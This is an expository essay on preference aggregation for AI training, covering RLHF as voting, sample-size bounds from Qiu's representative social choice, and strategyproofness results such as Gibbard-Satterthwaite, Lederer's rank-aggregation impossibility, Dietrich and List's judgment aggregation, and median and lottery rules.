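# Honest reporting and computational cost in aggregating a population's preferences for AI

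## Aggregating a population's preferences from a sample

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective decision, as elections, juries and shareholder meetings do. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, took its modern form in the 1950s. Developers of AI systems now face the same task because they train language models on the judgments of people who disagree about what a good answer is.

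Developers cannot ask everyone about everything, so they ask some people about some cases and combine the answers using a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns people's reports into a collective outcome. How well the outcome suits the whole population depends on the size of the sample, an effect that statisticians have good methods for analyzing. It also depends on whether people had reason to answer honestly, and on whether a computer can find the outcome that the rule prescribes in a reasonable time.

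### Human feedback as a vote

The usual way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a labeller picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score, so that the scores predict the labellers' choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

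The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scored option has a 73% chance of being chosen when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 2. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

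The formula assumes that each response has one true score, which every labeller perceives with some random error. In a survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object that this treats labellers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise. Suppose that 60% of labellers firmly prefer response A to response B and 40% firmly prefer B. The fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as if everybody leaned slightly towards A and often made mistakes. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model produces a response with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With equal starting probabilities and β = 10, the developer has in effect made a collective decision that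 turns a 60:40 split among labellers into odds of about 58 to 1 for A.

### Qiu's model

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024), a workshop paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, studies how much a sample can reveal about the population it is drawn from. Its model starts with a set of issues, each with a fixed number of possible outcomes. In language-model training, an issue might be a prompt and its outcomes the possible responses. Some issues matter more or come up more often, so the model assigns each one a probability. The population also has a distribution of preferences on each issue; for example, 70% might favour one outcome and 30% another.

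The mechanism has access to this information only through a sample of individual-issue pairs. For each pair, the developer draws an issue and a person at random and records that person's preference on that issue. The mechanism must use these records to choose a candidate, which is a list of collective preferences with one entry for each issue. The candidate must come from a given candidate space, such as the set of policies that a particular model can express.

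The candidate space limits how well an assistant can match people's preferences. Suppose there are two equally weighted issues: whether an assistant should give detailed medical answers, which 90% of people want, and whether it should give detailed legal answers, which 40% want and 60% do not. Suppose also that the assistant cannot treat the two subjects differently, so the candidate space holds only "detailed on both" and "cautious on both". Qiu measures a candidate by its population utility, the probability that it agrees with a randomly drawn person on a randomly drawn issue. "Detailed on both" scores (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 and "cautious on both" scores 0.35. Giving detailed medical answers and cautious legal ones, as most people prefer on each issue, would score 0.75, but the candidate space does not include that combination.

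With two outcomes per issue, Qiu's majority vote mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the most sampled answers. With a single issue and both outcomes available, this is ordinary majority voting. With linked issues it can override a majority, as it does here on legal answers. It could even override a unanimous population, if everyone wanted opposite things on two issues that every candidate treats alike. Halpern and colleagues report a related result by Ge and others. When a reward model's scores must be a linear function of a response's features, training can produce a model that ranks a response below one that every labeller likes less.

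### How large the sample must be

If a candidate is fixed in advance, the share of sampled answers it matches is an unbiased estimate of its population utility. The same estimate is biased for the winning candidate, because the mechanism selected it for its score on the sample and some of that score may be luck. A lucky fit is more likely when the candidate space is more varied.

The VC dimension measures this variety as the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidate space contains every combination of yes/no answers. In the example it is 1, because the candidate space contains both answers on medicine alone but only two of the four combinations on medicine and law together. A candidate space that contains every combination of answers to n issues has VC dimension n.

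Qiu carries over a classical theorem of learning theory to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population utility of the majority vote mechanism's choice is within 2ε of the best in the candidate space, provided that the sample size |S| satisfies

|S| ≥ (c/ε²) · VC · (log VC + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where VC is the VC dimension and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The 2 has a simple origin. The sample may flatter the winner by up to ε and may undersell the truly best candidate by up to ε. Leaving logarithms aside, the sample must grow in proportion to the VC dimension and to the inverse square of the error. The size of the population does not enter at all.

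To put numbers on the formula one needs a version with explicit constants. Lecture notes on learning theory from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give one: a sample of (8/ε²) · max{log(2/δ), 4d · log(32d/ε²)} suffices, where d is the VC dimension and ε now stands for the whole shortfall from the best candidate. At any ordinary confidence level the second term is the larger, and it yields these sample sizes:

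| VC dimension | Shortfall of at most 0.10 | Shortfall of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 332,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 4.1 million | 18 million |
| 1,000 | 48 million | 209 million |

Multiplying the VC dimension by ten requires a sample about twelve times as large, and halving the error requires one about four and a half times as large. The absolute sample sizes are pessimistic, since the bound has to hold for every conceivable population. The standard upper limits on a neural network's VC dimension grow with its number of weights, so for a language model with billions of weights, the formula would give a sample far larger than anyone could collect. The guarantee is therefore informative for small candidate spaces, or for large ones that training in effect keeps small, but it gives little direct assurance about a large model free to express any policy.

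Issues with more than two outcomes need a more general rule, because a person's ranking of several outcomes can agree with a candidate's ranking in part. Qiu's scoring mechanisms assign a number to each pair of rankings, one from the person and one from the candidate, and choose the candidate with the highest average score over the sample. A natural score is the count of pairs of outcomes that both rankings put in the same order. A similar guarantee holds, with a measure called Rademacher complexity in place of the VC dimension. For a finite number of issues |I| with N outcomes each, it suffices that

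|S| ≥ (c/ε²) · (|I| · N log N + log(1/δ)).

Doubling the number of issues roughly doubles the required sample. Going from three outcomes to ten raises N log N from 3.3 to 23, a sevenfold increase. These figures don't rely on any assumption about how issues are related, and a candidate space that links issues can require a smaller sample.

Some reasonable demands on an aggregation mechanism conflict no matter how large the sample is. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of fairness conditions unless it copies one voter. Qiu proves a counterpart for samples. When issues have at least three outcomes and the candidate space is unrestricted, no mechanism can do all of the following with near certainty as the sample grows: respect unanimous preferences, rank two outcomes only by how people compare those two, and settle on one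 order whenever the population is not evenly split. Restricting the candidate space sometimes removes the conflict, but it persists if the space has a cyclic structure that Qiu identifies. These conflicts arise even when everyone reports honestly.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound assumes a random sample of the population. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where developers have recruited labellers, and people who sign up there are not a random sample of the people the model will affect. Better recruitment could make the sample more representative, but two other assumptions are harder to satisfy by collecting data differently.

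The guarantee applies to the preferences people report, which may not be their true ones. In the assistant example, suppose that 40% of people want detail on both subjects, 10% want caution on both, and the remaining 50% want detailed medical answers and cautious legal ones but care more about the law. Since the assistant must treat both subjects alike, this last group would prefer caution on both. If the developer asks one of its members about medicine, an honest answer counts towards the candidate that person likes less, while asking for caution can only help them, whatever other people say. If the whole group asks for caution, reported support for detailed medical answers drops from 90% to 40%, and "cautious on both" wins with 60% of the reported answers. A larger sample would only make this result more certain, even though the winner's true population utility is 0.35, against 0.65 for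 the candidate it beat.

The guarantee also depends on finding the best-fitting candidate. Qiu defines the majority vote mechanism as the candidate with the highest agreement on the sample but gives no procedure for finding it. The search is easy if the candidate space contains every combination of answers, because one can take the majority on each issue separately. This method doesn't work when the issues are linked. Thirty yes/no issues have more than a billion combinations of answers, and no fast way to find the best candidate is known for many natural candidate spaces.

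Extending the argument behind the bound shows how it depends on these assumptions. Let γ be the probability that a sampled answer is false, and let α be the gap in measured utility between the best candidate on the sample and the one the computer finds. False answers can shift any candidate's measured utility by at most γ, so the shortfall in true population utility is at most 2ε + 2γ + α. In the example, half of the people answer half of the questions falsely, so γ is 0.25. Misreporting could therefore cause a loss of up to 0.5, and the actual loss was 0.3. Collecting more answers reduces ε but not γ, and it may increase α because the computer has more to process.

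Qiu concludes that the paper did not study incentive compatibility (whether honest reporting is in each participant's interest, given a stated assumption about the others) or computational tractability. He proposes work on both and on how they interact with generalisation, which is how closely an aggregate's fit on the sample matches its fit on the population. The October 2025 revision still lists both as open. Other alignment researchers treat incentive compatibility as a practical concern. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a 2026 conference paper, counts susceptibility to strategic manipulation among the possible faults of conventional preference learning.

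### Terms for honesty and computation

A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can get an outcome they like better by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three people who rate a response from 0 to 10, where each wants the collective rating to be close to their own. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the mechanism takes the average, the result is 5, and the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whatever that person reports. The median is strategyproof in this setting, but when people choose among several options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot.

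A mechanism is approximately strategyproof if no participant can gain more than a stated small amount by misreporting. The average of 1,000 ratings from 0 to 10 qualifies, because one person can change it by at most 0.01.

A problem, such as sorting a list, is tractable if a computer can solve it in time that grows as a polynomial of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known or expected. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

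Voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Conitzer and colleagues compare the two in an election with 23 voters: 4 rank the options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. B wins under the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking B, C, A. That ranking has 30 disagreements with the ballots, because 12 voters rank A above B, 10 rank C above B and 8 rank A above C. The Borda order, C, B, A, has 33.

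The same ballots show that the Borda count is not strategyproof. If one of the nine voters who rank B first and C second reports B, A, C instead, C falls to 24 points and ties with B. If ties are broken alphabetically, B wins, so that voter gets their first choice by misreporting their preferences.

In an idealised case, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted for RLHF ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response. At the best fit, each response's predicted rate of winning against a randomly drawn rival must equal its actual rate, since otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. The actual rate is the response's Borda score as a proportion, and the predicted rate rises with the reward, so rewards and Borda scores put the responses in the same order.

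Both rules also fit Qiu's definition of a scoring mechanism. For the Kemeny rule, the score is the number of pairs that the ballot and the candidate ranking put in the same order. For the Borda count, the score can be calculated by multiplying each option's points on the ballot by its points in the candidate ranking and adding up the products. The same statistical guarantee covers both rules, but finding the winner can take far more computation under the Kemeny rule. A Borda count takes one pass through the ballots and a sort. Checking every ranking for the Kemeny rule means checking 3.6 million rankings for ten options and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows.

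## Proofs that no fair rule always rewards honest reports

The Borda count is one of many voting rules that sometimes reward a false ballot. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every rule does, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and always pick exactly one winner without using chance. It assumes that voters may submit any ranking and that at least three options can win. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof, meaning that it never rewards a false ballot, only if it is a dictatorship, where one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard published another theorem in 1977 that covers rules that use chance.

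Suppose two voters rank four options b, a, c, d, and a third voter, Ana, ranks them a, b, c, d. Under the Borda count, b beats a by 8 points to 7. If Ana instead reports a, c, d, b, then b loses the two points she would have given it, and a wins by 7 to 6. The other two voters can also misreport by submitting b, c, d, a. If all three misreport, b and c tie on 6 points, even though they all honestly rank c third.

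### Why only dictatorships survive

One standard proof first shows that every strategyproof rule is monotonic. This means that if option x wins, and a voter then changes their ballot without moving anything from below x to above it, x still wins. Suppose the winner changed to y. If the old ballot ranked y above x, a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. If the old ballot ranked x above y, the new one does too, so a voter whose true ranking was the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. In both cases the rule would not be strategyproof.

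It follows that if an option can win at all, it wins whenever everyone ranks it first, because an option that wins on some set of ballots still wins after every voter moves it to the top. It also follows that y cannot win if everyone prefers some possible winner x to it. Otherwise y would still win after every voter moved x to the top, but x must win on those ballots.

Suppose everyone ranks a first and b last, so that a wins, and the voters then move b to the top of their ballots one after another. By the end b wins. Monotonicity allows no winner other than a or b at any step, so one voter, the pivot, switches the result from a to b. Her move still does this even if the voters who moved before her put a last and the voters still to move put a just above b.

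Now take a third option, c, and let everyone rank it above b while the pivot ranks a first. Option a still wins. Then let the voters who rank b last swap it with a. The winner can only be a or b, and it can't be b because everyone prefers c. So a wins even though every voter except the pivot ranks it last, and by monotonicity it wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. The same reasoning gives such a voter for every option. It must be the same voter each time, because otherwise two people could force different winners at once.

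The argument needs a third option, c, so it does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting is strategyproof.

A rule fails the test of always rewarding honest reports if even one combination of ballots gives one voter a reason to lie. The theorem does not show how often such combinations occur or how much the voter could gain by lying.

### When the outcome is a ranking

Qiu's mechanisms choose a list of rankings, one for each issue, from the candidate space. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not settle whether they can reward honesty, because it assumes that voters may hold any preferences over the options. If each possible list is an option, a single issue with four outcomes gives 24 options, one for each ranking. Somebody who ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d will presumably prefer the ranking b, a, c, d to d, c, b, a. Limits of this kind on preferences can make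 honest rules possible, as they do for the median of a set of ratings.

Most of this hope is now gone for a single ranking. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that voters judge a collective ranking by its Kemeny distance from their own. This distance is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. A voter whose ranking is a > b > c is at distance 1 from b > a > c and distance 2 from c > a > b, so she prefers b > a > c. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can bring the outcome closer to their true ranking by submitting a different one.

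Lederer requires two further properties. A rule is anonymous if its result does not depend on who cast which ballot, and unanimous if it ranks x above y whenever every voter does. No anonymous and unanimous rule is strategyproof when there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A developer could not easily give up anonymity here, because Qiu's model treats individuals as interchangeable.

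Dropping any one of the conditions makes the others achievable. A rule that always returns the same ranking, regardless of the ballots, is anonymous and strategyproof, and a dictatorship is unanimous and strategyproof. Some rules without a dictator, which Lederer credits to Athanasoglou and colleagues, are also unanimous and strategyproof, but they give voters different roles.

The impossibility also depends on the number of voters. With four options and three or five voters, Lederer's computer search found rules that meet every requirement. With five or more options and any odd number of voters from three up, no rule can meet them all if it must also respect any preference shared by all voters but one. The common rules all respect such preferences once there are many more voters than options, so the exception is of little use to a developer with thousands of respondents.

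A separate theorem of Lederer's covers odd numbers of voters directly. It applies to rules that, like the Kemeny rule, return the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking. No such rule is strategyproof with at least four options and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. With exactly four options, a computer check extends this result to every number of voters from three upwards.

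The proof uses nine ballots whose majorities form a cycle: a beats d, d beats b, and b beats a. Slightly changing a single ballot can break the cycle, and the majority ranking then determines the outcome. Since no voter may gain from such a change, the outcome for the original ballots cannot be far from the rankings of the voters who could make one, and only a, d, c, b satisfies all these limits. One of the nine voters truly ranks the options d, b, a, c. If she swaps her last two options, the same reasoning forces the outcome d, c, b, a. This outcome is at distance 2 from her true ranking, while the honest outcome is at distance 3, so she gains by lying.

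### The computer proof

Lederer's main theorem has no short proof of this kind. With two voters and five options there are 14,400 combinations of ballots, and a rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each. Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula with 227,880 yes/no variables and about 59 million clauses. If a suitable rule exists, some assignment of values to the variables satisfies the formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for such an assignment, showed in less than a minute that there is none. The result was the same for four voters and four options.

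Two arguments extend these cases to larger numbers. If a suitable rule existed for eight options, one could use it on five by adding the other three in a fixed order at the bottom of every ballot, where unanimity would keep them, and deleting them from the result. Likewise, one could turn a suitable rule for ten voters into a suitable rule for two by copying each ballot five times. If none of the five copies can gain by switching to a false ballot, the original voter can't either.

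The human-readable proof of the five-option case is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Manuel Eberl, a coauthor of the conference version, verified the whole theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Anyone who trusts the program need only check that the definitions are right. The mathematics is therefore about as secure as it can be, and the assumption most open to question is that people compare rankings by counting pairs.

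### Where the Kemeny rule does better

With three options or fewer the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given a suitable way of breaking ties. Lederer attributes this result to Athanasoglou and colleagues and gives an example of how the rule fails with four. Five voters rank the options as follows:

- a, b, c, d
- c, d, a, b
- d, b, a, c
- b, c, d, a
- a, d, c, b

The Kemeny rule returns d, a, b, c, which has 13 disagreements with the ballots. If the voter who ranks b first reports c, b, d, a instead, d, a, b, c has 14 disagreements. The ranking c, d, a, b has 13, so the rule returns it. The distance between the outcome and this voter's true ranking falls from 4 to 3.

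The new outcome puts c above both d and a, as she wants, but it no longer puts b above c, which she also wants. Lederer reports that Bossert and Sprumont proved in 2014 that this happens under the Kemeny rule for any number of options. A voter who changes the result by misreporting always loses at least one pair that the honest outcome had in her preferred order. This property is called betweenness strategyproofness because no false ballot can produce a ranking that lies between the voter's true ranking and the honest outcome.

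How much protection this gives depends on what people care about. Someone who counts all pairs equally will give up one to gain two, but someone who cares mainly about having b above c won't give up that pair. The Borda count lacks even this protection. In Ana's example, her false ballot changes the collective ranking from b, a, c, d to a, b, c, d, which is her own ranking, so she gives up nothing.

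The two impossibility theorems also cover different ways of weighting pairs of options. Lederer's theorem assumes that voters weigh every pair equally. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voters who care only about which option comes first, because they are in effect choosing a single winner. Whether some other weighting allows an attractive strategyproof rule is an open question.

### How much a false ranking can gain

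A rule that is not strategyproof might still be good enough if people gain very little by lying. Lederer measures this gain by the incentive ratio. For a given voter and set of ballots, it compares the number of pairs of options on which the outcome agrees with her true ranking when she misreports to the number when she is honest. The incentive ratio is the largest value of the first number divided by the second, over all voters and sets of ballots. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 when m is ten.

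| Rule | Incentive ratio for m options (m at least 4) | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count and other rules that award points by rank | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Squared Kemeny rule, which squares each ballot's distance before adding up | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Kemeny rule | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | Between 35 and 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 8 |

The lower figure for the Kemeny rule comes from a set of ballots that leaves two rankings tied for first place. With ten options, the two rankings disagree on 36 of the 45 pairs. The tie-break selects the ranking that agrees with one voter's true preferences on only one pair. If she swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, the other ranking wins, and it agrees with her true preferences on 35 pairs.

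The ratio for the Borda count is unbounded because a voter who agrees with the outcome on no pair can still gain by misreporting, and any gain is infinitely large relative to zero. She may gain only one pair or many. Lederer describes an election in which every possible ranking has exactly one supporter, so all options tie. Suppose there are ten options and the tie-break order is the exact reverse of one voter's ranking. By moving her favourite from first place to sixth, she raises five other options above the remaining four and gets 20 pairs in the order she wants. Such an election would need 3.6 million voters evenly split among all the rankings, so the example shows what is possible but is little guide to what a typical respondent could achieve. Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who agrees with the outcome on no pair cannot gain by misreporting.

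The Minimal Compromise rule sorts the options by the worst place any voter gives them. Lederer proves that its ratio is the lowest possible among unanimous rules that score each option by how often it appears at each rank. But if every option is last on at least one ballot, they all tie and the tie-break order determines the entire ranking. This would almost always happen with thousands of respondents and a contested issue.

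A fair rule can better limit the gain from lying when a few people rank many options. Lederer points to a rule from his earlier work, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, that guarantees each of n voters about 1/n of the pairs. With three voters and ten options, everyone gets at least 15 of the 45 pairs, so nobody can more than triple their count by lying. This suits a small committee ranking a long list of applicants better than it suits language model training, where many people each compare a few responses.

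### Yes/no issues that the candidate space ties together

Labellers often choose between only two responses, and neither impossibility theorem covers a single issue with two outcomes. Majority voting is strategyproof in that case, since a false answer can only help the outcome the person likes less. Qiu's majority vote mechanism is also strategyproof for several yes/no issues if the candidate space contains every combination of answers and people's preferences on one issue don't depend on the result on another, because it then decides each issue separately.

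This protection disappears when the candidate space ties issues together. Suppose there are three issues and only two candidates, "yes to all three" and "no to all three". The mechanism has four other sampled answers, two of them "yes" and two "no". A fifth person wants yes on issue 1 but no on issues 2 and 3, and the developer asks her only about issue 1. If she honestly answers "yes", then "yes to all three" wins by 3 to 2 and she gets what she wants only on issue 1. If she falsely answers "no", then "no to all three" wins and she gets what she wants on issues 2 and 3.

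In the earlier example of medical and legal answers, people had a reason to lie because they cared more about the law. The woman in this example weights all three issues equally, as the mechanism's measure of success would if each were equally likely to come up. As in the earlier example, a false answer can only help her. Ana's false Borda ballot was riskier because it gave extra points to c and d, which could have helped one of them win if they had been more popular.

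The incentive would affect many people. If everyone's preferences on the three issues were independent coin tosses, three quarters of people would want the same answer on two issues and the opposite on the third. The developer would ask a third of those people about the issue on which their preference differs, so a quarter of all respondents would do worse by answering honestly. With 101 tied issues, the share would be 46%.

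The developer could remove the incentive in this example by asking people which of the two candidates they prefer. But the candidates for a language model are entire policies, which nobody can fully compare, and there are far more than two of them. When there are three or more candidates and people may rank them in any order, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies in full to a rule that chooses one of them.

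### Independence between issues

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) identify a general condition behind this kind of manipulation. They study groups that must reach collective judgments on logically connected propositions. In their main example, three committee members decide whether a candidate deserves tenure. Under the university's rules, she does if and only if she is good at both teaching and research.

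| | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgments contradict the university's rules. The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting on teaching and research and deducing the tenure decision from the results. The candidate then gets tenure. But if member 3 cares only about the tenure decision, he can block tenure by falsely voting "no" on research. If the committee votes on tenure alone, nobody has a reason to lie, but the committee reaches no view on teaching or research.

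Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's judgment on a proposition could reverse that judgment by misreporting their own judgments, whether or not they would want to. They prove that, if people may submit any complete and consistent set of judgments, a rule is not manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on what people say about that proposition. Monotonicity here means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. Deducing the tenure decision from the other two votes violates independence, which is why member 3 had an opportunity to manipulate the decision.

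For the tied issues, the theorem implies that the only rules free of manipulation are those that ignore people's answers. Suppose that people can answer all three questions in any combination, but the outcome must be yes to all or no to all. Under independence, the outcome on issue 1 can depend only on the answers about issue 1, and the outcome on issue 2 only on the answers about issue 2. These two outcomes are always the same, so neither can depend on any answers.

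This result is stricter than it may look, because Dietrich and List define manipulation so broadly. A direct vote between the two candidates gives the woman in the illustration no reason to lie. It still counts as manipulable, because she could get her way on issue 1 by voting for "yes to all three", even though she would lose on issues 2 and 3. Dietrich and List also assume that each person submits a complete set of judgments, whereas Qiu's respondents answer one question at a time, so the theorem does not carry over directly. But the illustration shows that dependence between issues can create a real incentive to lie in Qiu's setting too.

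Dietrich and List show that when the propositions are connected closely enough, every rule except dictatorship can be manipulated. A chain of logical steps must lead from any proposition, or its negation, to any other, using other propositions as background assumptions if needed. The theorem also requires that the group's judgments be consistent and complete, and that the group not always accept or always reject any proposition. The tenure case meets the condition on connections, as does ranking three or more options, where the propositions have the form "x is better than y".

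This result is compatible with the finding that the Kemeny rule is strategyproof with three options, because the two results use different tests for manipulation. Dietrich and List count a lie as manipulation if it gets the voter her way on one pair, even if she loses two others, while Lederer counts it only if she gains more pairs than she loses. Dietrich and List's stricter test is the appropriate one when a developer doesn't know which issues matter most to people, since it guards against a lie by someone who cares about one issue above all others.

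Dietrich and List discuss two ways around their impossibility result. The first is to leave some questions undecided, for instance by accepting a proposition only if a large majority supports it. In the tenure case, a threshold above three quarters of the votes keeps the judgments consistent and the rule free of manipulation. However, a language model has to respond to a prompt, so an undecided question would leave its behaviour to chance or to its earlier training. The second is to use ordinary majority voting on each proposition, which is consistent and free of manipulation if people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side of all the opponents.

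## Proofs that medians, lotteries and payments can reward honesty

An order from left to right also helps when a group has to choose a point on a scale, where the median, unlike the mean, rewards honesty. Suppose a developer asks five people how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions, from 0 to 10, and their ideal points are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The person whose ideal point is 9 can raise the mean from 5.4 to 5.6 by reporting 10, but she can't raise the median above 5.

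One way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is to limit the preferences that people may hold, as a scale does. Rules can also use chance or charge people money.

### Medians

Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one ideal point and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of it. If the points are on opposite sides, a person may prefer the farther one, so someone whose ideal is 5 might prefer 9 to 4. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such people, the median ideal point beats every other point in a majority vote and nobody can gain by lying.

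*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies which other rules reward honesty in this setting. With n people, a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient exactly when it returns the median of their n ideal points and n − 1 points that the designer fixed beforehand. A rule is efficient if it never picks a point when another would suit everyone better. Moulin considered only rules that depend on people's ideal points and nothing else, but *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that every efficient and strategyproof rule is of this kind.

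The fixed points act like the ballots of imaginary voters. With five people there are four of them, and their position makes a large difference:

| Fixed points | Outcome for ideals 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | Outcome for ideals 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 |

Placing two fixed points at each end gives the ordinary median. Placing all four fixed points at 0 selects the lowest ideal point. Placing all four at 4 makes 4 the default, and the outcome changes only if all five people want to move it in the same direction. Evenly spaced points give a minority some weight. When three people want 0 and two want 10, the ordinary median is 0, while the evenly spaced rule returns 4, which is also the mean.

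Weymark's proof that no one gains by misreporting covers all of these rules. If the outcome is a person's ideal point, she has nothing to gain. If the outcome is below her ideal point, she wants to raise it, but her honest report is already above the outcome. Raising her report therefore changes nothing, and lowering it either lowers the outcome or leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the outcome is above her ideal point.

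More rules are possible if people need not count equally. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti described these generalised median voter schemes in 1993 using coalitions. As Weymark explains, the designer lists, for each point on the scale, the coalitions strong enough to hold the outcome at or below that point. The outcome is the lowest point where the people whose ideals lie at or below it form one of the coalitions listed for it. A hospital might decide that any three of the five people are enough, or any two if one of them is the chief physician. If the chief physician is the person at 3, the outcome is 3 instead of 5, because she and the person at 2 are enough.

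All these guarantees depend on preferences having a single peak. Suppose the person at 9 thinks half-cautious medical answers are the most dangerous kind and would rather have 3 than 5. She can get 3 by reporting 0. The options also need a scale that everyone accepts, which is plausible for a general setting such as caution but less so for different responses to one prompt.

Gaps in the scale can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the model cannot be set anywhere between 4 and 6, so the developer rounds the median to the nearer available setting. If the person in the middle has an ideal of 4.5 but prefers 6 to 4, she can report 5.5 and get 6. Her ideal point alone does not reveal which side of the gap she prefers. Rounding does not create this incentive if everyone prefers whichever setting is closer to their ideal. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de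 Barreda, 2010) characterises the strategyproof rules for such preferences, a larger class that includes medians with jumps, which can accommodate limits on what is feasible.

### Several dimensions

A developer with several scales to set can take the median on each one separately. This remains strategyproof if two conditions hold. First, every combination of settings must be possible, so that the set of outcomes is a box, such as all pairs of numbers from 0 to 10. Second, moving one setting closer to a person's ideal must help that person, whatever the other settings are.

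For yes/no issues, separate majority votes are strategyproof under similar conditions. A theorem in the textbook chapter *Aggregation* identifies all the strategyproof rules that can produce every combination of outcomes in this case. These rules decide each issue separately, using a list of the coalitions whose support is enough to pass it.

Such rules can make everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on three features, and each person likes two features and dislikes the third, a different one for each person. Each person values a liked feature at 1 and the disliked one at −3. Every feature passes by two votes to one, so everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. They would all have preferred no features, but no single voter can gain by lying.

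A worse problem arises when the feasible set is not a box, because the separate medians may form an infeasible combination. Suppose a response can have at most ten sentences, divided among explanation, examples and warnings. One person's ideal is 4, 4 and 2 sentences, another's is 5, 0 and 5, and a third's is 0, 5 and 5. The medians are 4, 4 and 5, which total 13. If the developer shrinks all three in proportion, the response gets about 3.1, 3.1 and 3.8 sentences, and the first person misses her ideal by a total of 3.7. But if she claims to want 5, 5 and 0, the medians become 5, 5 and 5, which shrink to 3.3 each, and she misses her ideal by only 2.7.

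The median on each scale was strategyproof, but the repair that made the result feasible removed this property by letting a person's report about one part affect the others. Qiu's candidate spaces have the same problem whenever they tie issues together. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by assuming that the average features of the available policies fill a box, a condition that its median of learned rewards requires.

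### Lotteries

Some voting rules that use chance are strategyproof whatever way people rank the options. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two examples. One rule draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Neither rule gives voters a reason to lie. Under the first, a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her true favourite on top. Under the second, her ballot affects only the choice between the two drawn options, so she does best to rank them honestly.

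Gibbard proves that every strategyproof rule for turning rankings without ties into a probability for each option is a random mixture of rules that are each either unilateral, meaning that only one voter's ballot affects the result, or restricted to two fixed options. A rule is strategyproof here if no voter can raise her expected utility by lying, for any utilities that fit her true ranking.

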